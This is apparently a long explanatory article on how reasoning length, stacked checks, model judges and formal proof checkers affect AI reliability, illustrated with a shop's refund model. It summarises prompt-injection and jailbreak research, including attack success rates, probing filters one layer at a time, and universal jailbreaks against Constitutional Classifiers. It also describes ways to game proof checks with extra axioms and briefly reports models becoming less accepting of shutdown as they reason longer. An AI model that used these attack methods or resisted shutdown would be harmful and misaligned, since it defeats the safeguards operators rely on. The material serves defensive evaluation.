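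Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but randomness accounted for a larger share of the error in the longer half. They found the same for coding agents that took more actions than usual on a SWE-bench task. A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the random share for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4, but this effect was weaker than the difference between longer and shorter answers.

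The random share of error can rise even as total error falls. If the systematic part falls from 6 to 2 and the random part from 4 to 3, the total halves while the random share rises from 40% to 60%. Random mistakes are also easier to catch by asking again. But as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent that acts in the world often can't start again. For example, a better second attempt doesn't undo a refund the agent has already paid.

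These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Reports on a newer model suggest that the problem persists, but they don't measure it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic wrote that outside pilot users had noticed worse performance at higher effort levels. Anthropic's staff said the model kept reconsidering its answer and repeating checks, especially at higher effort. The company adds that its measurements don't support all of the feedback it received.

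### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

Longer reasoning might also give a model time to recognize a trick. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In many of the experiments, the prompt contained a mathematics problem and a block of text that the model had to ignore. An attacker used this text to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. The researchers varied the attacker's effort and the length of the model's reasoning.

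Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort. But for a given amount of effort, the success rate in many settings fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the model had to answer a question from a web page containing hidden instructions. The researchers hadn't trained the models to resist these particular attacks, so the gain came from the reasoning alone. If no attack succeeds in 100 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

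Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker seeking harmful information succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned, often by wording the request so that answering it arguably broke no rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to a law and the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't close a loophole. Similarly, a refund model can't determine whether a coat worn once indoors counts as "unused" if the shop has never defined the term.

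At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. The logic puzzles showed the same pattern. Attackers can therefore pursue two new aims, making the model reason too little or making it waste its reasoning. The shop can watch for both by measuring how long the model reasons.

Forty human red-teamers also tried to get o1-preview to produce content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The model ran at five levels of reasoning effort, and the red-teamers didn't know which one they were attacking. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks for each level. The researchers then tried these attacks at the other levels.

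| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers took about twice as long to break the model at the highest level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded at every level. The small differences in attempts between levels 2, 3 and 4 mean little because each level had only 20 successes.

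### When the reasoning itself does harm

The OpenAI experiments judged the model by its final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 smaller open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and the results were much the same when judged that way. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of hidden instructions, compared with 35% with the smallest. It kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

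The researchers then checked the reasoning for the same failures, regardless of the final answer, and the trend reversed. R1-Qwen-14B's score against hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew. Some decline is unavoidable, because continuing a text can add failures but can't remove any. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking information, the chance of a leak would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

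Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the refund model's instructions contain a discount code for staff. If the model writes out the code in its reasoning while deciding not to reveal it, and the shop displays that reasoning, the customer can read the code. But a customer who wants a forbidden refund gains nothing if the model considers the refund in its reasoning and then refuses it. Wu and colleagues likewise consider the reversal less worrying for prompt injection than for secrets or dangerous information.

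Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also use tools while they reason, so a harmful action can happen before there is a final answer to check. The researchers simulated this with models that had no real tools. With a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, one Phi-4 model resisted every attack, but with 8,000 it resisted only about 87%. The comparison may exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning, because a model with 100 tokens has little chance to use a tool.

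### Attack rates for 2026 models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares how often prompt injections succeed with extended reasoning on and off. Attackers had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer's graphical interface, and 10 attempts in each of 129 web-browsing scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

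| Setting | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Browsing | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Browsing | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
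| Browsing | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Reasoning made a large difference in only three of the nine comparisons. It cut the attack success rate by more than half for Opus 4.8 in coding and for Sonnet 5 in computer use, but raised it by more than three quarters for Opus 4.8 in browsing. The differences for Opus 5 are small and may be due to chance. In computer use, for example, all the successful attacks on it came from one of the 14 scenarios, whether reasoning was on or off. Comparing results with reasoning on and off also can't show whether even longer reasoning would help.

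The choice of model mattered more. With reasoning on, the attack success rate in coding was 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for its successor, Opus 5. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the increase.

Training and reasoning may also reinforce each other. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, and even light training on examples of attacks increases the benefit. Opus 5 doesn't show this pattern, but attacks on it already succeeded so rarely that reasoning had little left to improve.

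### The attacker's budget

Attackers can also make more attempts, which raises their chance of success even when the model uses extended reasoning. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which was using a graphical interface with extended reasoning on. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In another test in the Opus 5 system card, where all the models used extended reasoning, going from one attempt to 15 raised the attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 2.0% against Opus 5, and from 3.1% to 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

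Zaremba and colleagues gave their automated attacker at most 25 attempts, so their results are weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker with a large budget, such as GPT-Red.

Costs can also favour the attacker. Suppose the shop's model handles 10,000 conversations a day and uses one cent's worth of reasoning in each. The shop doesn't know which customer is the attacker, so it has to use longer reasoning in every conversation. Reasoning ten times as long costs an extra $900 a day. If this cuts the success rate of an attack from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average instead of 100. At one cent per attempt, the average cost of a fraudulent refund rises from $1 to $10, which is still far less than the refund if the coat costs $200. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked.

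However, the shop is more likely to notice 1,000 attempts than 100, and it can block the account. The attackers in Anthropic's tests could practise on the exact system they meant to attack, but Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't. The shop can also save long reasoning for expensive decisions, as Zaremba and colleagues suggest. If one conversation in 50 involves a large refund, using ten times as much reasoning in those cases adds only $18 a day.

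A model can behave differently when it reasons for longer, so the shop should test it at the effort levels it will use. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%.

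## Do several different checks miss the same errors?

If no single check is reliable enough, the shop can use several. A second model can read the refund model's reply, a program can recalculate the amount, and a filter can look for signs of an attack. But different checks often miss the same errors, so adding one usually helps less than its own miss rate suggests.

### The arithmetic of stacked checks

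Suppose the shop sends a reply only if two checks both accept it, and each check misses 5% of wrong replies. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. More generally, if each check misses a share q of errors and the misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checks always miss the same errors. If ρ = 0.4, both checks miss 0.0025 + 0.019 = 0.0215, or about 2.2% of wrong replies, which is nearly nine times the 0.25% for independent checks.

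| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| 0.2 | 1.20% | 0.21% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 0.41% |
| 0.6 | 3.10% | 0.60% |

Dividing the formula by q gives the share of one check's misses that the other also misses, q + ρ(1 − q). With q = 5% and ρ = 0.4, this is 43%. The second check catches 95% of all wrong replies but only 57% of those that got past the first. As q gets smaller, the share approaches ρ, so even two excellent checks with a correlation of 0.4 together let through about 40% of the wrong replies that one alone would.

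Stacking checks also adds false rejections. If each of two checks rejects 5% of correct replies, together they reject 9.75% when their mistakes are independent and 7.85% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.4.

With three or more checks, the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how many errors get through. Suppose three checks each miss 100 of 1,000 wrong replies, and every pair shares 20 misses. All three checks may miss the same 20 replies, or each pair may share a different 20, with no reply missed by all three. If a reply must pass all three checks, 20 wrong replies get through in the first case and none in the second. If it must pass only two, 20 get through in the first case and 60 in the second.

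*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves this point in general and tests it on 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, a few wrong answer keys would noticeably change the observed percentage.

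The shop can measure the overlap by running all its checks on 1,000 replies it knows to be wrong. When two checks each miss 50, they should have about 2 or 3 missed replies in common if their misses are independent, and about 21 or 22 if the correlation between their misses is 0.4.

### Programs written independently

Aircraft engineers faced the same question when they considered having several teams write the same program and putting the results to a vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

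The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently.

Supporters of the voting method objected that professional teams working under stricter rules would share fewer faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only whether failures are independent, and hadn't claimed that several versions are useless. A vote among three programs can still fail less often than one program, but the experiment shows that engineers can't calculate how much less often by multiplying the programs' failure rates.

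Programs written without any copying can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the mathematics of this a year earlier. Suppose 5% of wrong refund replies are hard to spot, and each of two checks misses 80% of these and 1% of the rest. Each check then misses about 5% of wrong replies overall. Even if the checks err independently on any given reply, they both miss the same 3.2% of wrong replies, almost all of them hard to spot.

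### Mistakes that language models share

Language models have more in common than the students did, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using published results for 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

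More accurate models also had more similar errors. Goel and colleagues reported the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). This makes one leading model less useful for checking another.

Some of the agreement comes from multiple-choice questions, which offer few ways to be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. But models also share mistakes when they write their own answers. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that on 53% of the MATH benchmark problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

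Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Nothing in a string favours any letter, so shared knowledge can't explain agreement between models. Yet some pairs agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measure corrects for a general preference for one letter, so the models must have reacted similarly to particular strings.

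### The effective number of votes

When several models act as judges and vote, the correlation between their errors reduces how much information the votes contain. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is instead 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be under independence. The n votes therefore estimate an average as precisely as a smaller number of independent votes, called the effective number of votes:

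n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many judges are added, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. As Bay and Yearick show, it gets halfway there with about 1/ρ judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

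The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation with independent errors, the vote was right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation. The right answer was the one most of 100 human readers chose, and many of the pairs were ambiguous. In half of the cases that all nine judges got wrong, they saw a contradiction where most readers didn't, so they may have used a broader definition of contradiction. But Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.44, on RewardBench, where a judge must say which of two replies is better.

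The effective number of votes alone doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right, which also depends on how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives an example, and the table shows its results for 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority is right |
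|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies are equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes, yet their majority was right slightly more often than that of the mixed panel, which is equivalent to 3.83. The difference was only seven pairs, and the mixed panel did better on 300 pairs about the safety of replies (71.3% against 68.0%). Adding weak judges can therefore give a panel more independent votes without making it more accurate.

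Using judges from different companies didn't help much either. On RewardBench, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, partly because the small models make many additional mistakes.

The formula is more useful for deciding how much to trust a comparison. Suppose the shop has ten judges compare two refund models on 100 questions. If it treats the 1,000 votes as independent observations, it will be too confident. Hossain and colleagues simulated such comparisons using real votes from ten judges. Counting every vote separately gave a statistically significant result in 79% of cases, while counting each question once did so in 52%.

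### Polling models about the truth

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether polling models repeatedly makes answers more truthful when no automatic check can be used. Each of five open models answered every yes-or-no question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events that happened after the models' training data ended. They tried five ways of combining the votes, including a simple majority and giving more weight to confident answers. None consistently beat a single answer, and all did about as well as guessing on those later events.

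The models predicted other models' answers better than they identified correct answers. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, so weighting votes by confidence could strengthen a shared mistake.

These tests were small, with 100 questions in each of three sets and 35 in the expert set, so they could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept questions that leading models got wrong. That selection would produce shared errors even if models' mistakes were otherwise fairly independent. The study therefore shows that polling isn't a dependable way to find the truth, but it doesn't rule out that polling sometimes helps.

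*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, appears to be a later version of this study. It also concludes that polling usually doesn't make answers more truthful, and suggests using it to find questions that need a closer look.

### When combining checks helps

Voting across models can still be better than asking one model repeatedly. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer that different models agreed on scored up to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than taking a majority vote among one model's answers. Different models are less likely to share a mistake that one model makes repeatedly. The gain disappeared where the models had no recoverable errors.

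However, a simple majority often outvotes the best model when that model is right. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Finding out which model is best requires test questions with known answers, which could also be used to give better models more votes.

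Suppose several judges vote between two options and their errors are independent. The ideal weight for a judge that is right with probability a is ln(a/(1 − a)). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge outvotes five of the weaker ones. If the weaker judges share their errors, their combined weight should be even lower.

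*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) describes Weaver, which combines weighted scores from reward models and language-model judges to choose among a model's answers. It estimates how reliable each one is mostly from how their scores agree, so it needs few questions with known answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question, and none of the reward models or judges was larger than Llama. The answers Weaver selected were right 87.7% of the time on average, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

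Kohli had less success with weighting. A standard method that also infers reliability from agreement scored 70.7% on the sentence pairs, while a simple majority vote scored 72.0%. If most judges share a mistake, such a method can count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Kohli's judges were also about equally accurate, so giving some of them more weight could help little. Weaver had verifiers that varied more in quality, and a large set of answers that often included a correct one.

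A trained combiner can also learn when to be cautious. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) tested one on questions that included a plausible but false option and an option expressing uncertainty. The combiner chose the false option 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for a majority vote and 33.7% for the best single model. Part of this gain probably comes from abstention, because the combiner often chose the option expressing uncertainty when the models disagreed.

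Weights can become outdated. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model that writes the answers changes, since the verifier may catch a new model's mistakes more or less often.

The shop will probably gain most from checks that use different information. A program that calculates the refund deadline from the delivery date doesn't use the customer's message, so a persuasive message can't change its result. The delivery date may still be wrong, but that is unlikely to be why a language model misread the policy.

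### Layers against an attacker

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-tested example of stacked checks against jailbreaks. One filter checks the user's request, another checks the reply as the model writes it, and the model's own training to refuse is a third layer. Anthropic trained the filters on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

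*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people tried to get forbidden answers on chemical weapons. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

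Attackers had found ways to make a harmful exchange look harmless to a filter that checked only the request or only the reply, for instance by having the model reply in code words. In the January 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a filter therefore checks the request and reply together. A first check screens every conversation using signals from inside the model, and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computation. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and added about 1% to the computation required. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness.

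These results are much better than those of most single defences, but outside testers have kept finding ways through. The automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It needs a great many attempts, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice the attack and block the account.

A low average miss rate is not enough against an attacker, who needs only one input that passes every layer. Suppose three layers each stop 95% of attacks, independently of one another. A random attack would get through all three about once in 8,000 attempts, and an automated search can make that many.

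The attacker may need far fewer attempts if the system reveals which layer rejected an input. They can then work on one layer at a time, keeping the wording that passed the earlier ones. If each layer takes 20 attempts on average, getting past all three takes about 60 attempts instead of 8,000, as long as the tricks for different layers can be combined. The shop should therefore give the same reply whichever check rejected a message, and count rejections per customer so that it can stop attackers before they succeed.

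## Do proof checkers and exact rules escape these limits?

Tests, critics and filters all accept some wrong outputs, and combining them helps less than their separate error rates suggest. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a system can safely retry until a proof passes. But it can only check statements in a formal language, and most of a shop's refund policy isn't written in one. Simple rules enforced by ordinary code are similarly reliable, but they too can only check requirements that have been stated formally.

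### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical statements and proofs. A Lean proof must be complete, with every step applying one of a small set of logical rules. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step. It applies the same checks whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search, and persuasive wording cannot get a bad step accepted.

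A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, we can prove that a program works on every list by proving that it works on the empty list and that, whenever it works on a list, it also works on that list with one more item. The kernel checks both parts, whereas a test suite can try only finitely many lists.

In the retry formula, this makes f, the share of wrong answers that pass, almost zero. A model that finds a valid proof only once in 100 attempts then needs 100 attempts on average, but the one that passes is valid, so cheap models become useful. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, try to prove 1,325 theorems about programs, then gave its failures to Claude Opus 5.5. Luna proved 1,146 of them and Opus proved the other 179. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone,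 though records were missing for some of Luna's sessions. A less reliable checker would have accepted some of Luna's failures as proofs.

More computation also keeps improving results for longer. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proves them correct in Lean. The share of problems it solved rose without levelling off as computation increased by several orders of magnitude.

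### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the shop wants a program that sorts prices, and somebody specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. This Lean program and its proof meet the specification:

```lean
def sortPrices (prices : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem in_order (prices : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sortPrices prices) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores the prices and returns an empty list. The theorem states that no item in the output is larger than a later one, which is true of an empty list because it has no items, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof. A property-based test can have the same gap, but a proof may give people more confidence in the useless program.

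The specification also needs to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input, which in Lean is `List.Perm (sortPrices prices) prices`. An empty output then fails unless the input is empty too. Requiring only that the same numbers appear in both lists would let a program drop repeats and turn [5, 3, 3] into [3, 5]. For plain numbers, sorted order and rearrangement together determine the output. If the shop sorts whole orders by price, these requirements don't settle which of two equally expensive orders comes first. They also don't limit how long the program takes.

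Retrying makes such gaps more dangerous. A system that keeps trying until a proof passes is likely to end up with whatever program is easiest to prove correct, such as one that returns an empty list instead of sorting its input.

Expert review can miss similar gaps. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for 1,006 programming-competition problems, mostly with the help of an AI agent, and human experts reviewed them. The researchers then tested the specifications on deliberately wrong outputs and found that 60 specifications accepted some of these outputs. One was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 for both if the number isn't there. It accepted [−9, −8], although a list has no negative positions.

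Models can also help find faulty specifications by challenging them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software projects rewritten in Lean, lets a model submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that the official code violates it. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. It wouldn't expose the bad sorting specification, though, because that specification is too easy to meet.

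### Axioms, translations and bugs

Many Lean proofs rely on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but anyone can add others, and a false one can be used to prove anything. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`, so these problems are easy to detect if somebody checks the list.

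*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) shows why it is worth checking which axioms a proof uses. An agent using Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules. Once the researchers excluded proofs that used disallowed axioms, it had solved 96 with very high reasoning effort and 89 with low effort. Disallowed axioms are not necessarily false, but they can add to what a proof relies on. For example, some Lean commands settle a question by running compiled code, so a proof that uses them relies on the compiler as well as the kernel.

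Serbanuta and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if the theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the original and the proof uses no axioms beyond the standard three. They then check every accepted proof again in a clean copy of the project.

The code that runs may also differ from the code in the proof, because Lean lets a programmer attach a faster implementation to a definition. The proof covers the definition, but the computer runs the attached code, which could do something else. Ye and colleagues screen submissions for this trick.

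A similar gap can arise without cheating. Serbanuta and colleagues translate programs from Rust, another programming language, into Lean before proving anything about them. If the translation is wrong, so is the conclusion about the Rust program. They ran 105 of the 1,007 translated programs on 19,555 test cases in total, and the output always matched that of the original. This is good evidence, but it has the limits of ordinary testing.

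Finally, the kernel is a program and can have bugs. It is small enough for experts to study closely, and users can run a proof through a second checker, such as Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean. The second checker might share a mistake with the first, as independently written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but the risk is far smaller than with a language model as judge.

### How often models can prove their code correct

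Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked nine models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs meet them. The models usually had five attempts, with error messages in between. The tasks were in Lean and in two languages, Dafny and Verus, that leave much of the proof to an automatic solver. The table compares the best single model on each part of this benchmark with later results. Vero is harder because the model has to write and prove every part of a project.

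| Benchmark | Task | Best system | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, Dafny | Write code and proof | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| Vericoding, Verus | Write code and proof | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| Vericoding, Lean | Write code and proof | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| VeriContest | Prove given code, one attempt | GPT-5.5 | 13.8% |
| VeriContest | Write specification, code and proof | GPT-5.5 | 6.8% |
| VeriContest, restated in Lean | Prove given code, up to 40 checks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% |
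| Vero | Write and prove a whole project | Best agent tested | 63% (27 of 43) |

Bursuc and colleagues also report higher figures of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, which count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. For most checks, such a figure would be misleading because users would not know which model's answer to trust. A proof checker identifies the valid proof, so a user who runs all nine models can get these results.

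The jump from 13.8% to 100% on VeriContest overstates how much models improved between May and October 2026. GPT-5.5 had a single attempt in Verus, while Opus 5.5 worked as an agent in Lean and could test drafts any number of times before each official check. Serbanuta and colleagues also work for Asymptotic, which built the verifier. The change of language probably isn't the main reason for the higher score, since Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs when the researchers ran it in Verus.

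Reasoning and feedback seem to matter a lot. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean vericoding tasks on newer models with reasoning switched off. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved only 24.6%, and models from the leading American companies gained at most four percentage points over their predecessors.

Whole projects remain difficult. Every system tested failed on the same ten of Vero's 43 projects, mostly because of properties that depend on several parts of the software at once. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of first proving general facts they could reuse.

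A solved task may still have the wrong specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, while another 15% had poor translations of the original. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but the task wasn't quite the intended one. Weak specifications are probably overrepresented among the successes because they are easier to meet.

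### Translating ordinary language

Most specifications start as ordinary sentences. Translating one into a formal statement is called autoformalization, and Lean can confirm only that the result is well formed. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), one agent translated 227 university-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but two language-model judges both considered the translation faithful in only 57.7% of cases.

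Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two reviewers looked more closely at 54 translations from these models that GPT-5.2 had rejected and found real errors in only 4, so the true rate of faithful translation is probably well above 83%. However, one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly assessing its own work.

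In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) look for a translation that is at least strict enough, even if it isn't exact. One example is a security rule that all methods of a web interface must have logging enabled. A language model wrote ten formal versions of the rule. Four allow an interface with no methods, while three require at least one. The looser reading is unsafe because Amazon's cloud service, where the rule applies, treats an interface with no logging as a violation. A majority vote would have chosen that reading because it was the most common.

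Their method avoids the vote:

1. A language model writes several candidate formulas.
2. A solver works out which candidates are stricter than which others.
3. The search starts from the strictest. Before moving to a looser one, the solver works out exactly which extra cases it would allow.
4. A language model, called the oracle, judges whether all these extra cases comply with the original sentence. If so, the search moves on. If not, it stays where it is.

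In the example, the extra cases are the interfaces with no methods. Nothing in the rule permits them, so the search keeps the stricter version.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen formula allows nothing the sentence forbids, provided the oracle never wrongly accepts. If the oracle wrongly rejects, the formula is merely stricter than necessary. They checked their proofs in Lean, but Lean can't establish that a language model never wrongly accepts. They also acknowledge that no proof can show that a formula captures the meaning of an English sentence.

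In 20 cases judged by an expert, the method never chose an unsafe formula, while a majority vote chose one in five cases. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a method with no failures in 20 cases could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. When the same oracle was asked about each whole formula instead of the difference between two, the result was an unsafe choice in five cases and the rejection of every candidate in six others. The smaller questions about differences were evidently easier to answer correctly.

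A solver could settle 23 of the 30 checks that the oracle had accepted, and it showed that the oracle was wrong on one. In a larger study of 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices caused by the oracle. They count ten more cases, in which no candidate was strict enough, as abstentions. But the software starts from the strictest candidates without checking them with the oracle, so it would have returned an unsafe formula in those cases too, bringing the total to at least 13 unsafe results. Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote and judged the candidates, so a single misreading could affect both steps.

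### Mathematics with and without Lean

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs come with Lean versions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says proofs without a formal check may contain errors, International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

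Some errors turned up within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. At that point, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

Lean catches errors such as a wrong sign in a proof, but not in the statement being proved. When a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians can therefore concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what the manuscript claims, and on which axioms the proof uses. Without a Lean proof, they also have to read every step, which can take months for a long proof. Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or important.

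### Exact rules in ordinary code

A check can also be exact without a proof if its rule is simple enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a database access code, in the hidden instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and rewriting the most successful ones for the next. The researchers compared nine setups, from no defence to all defences combined.

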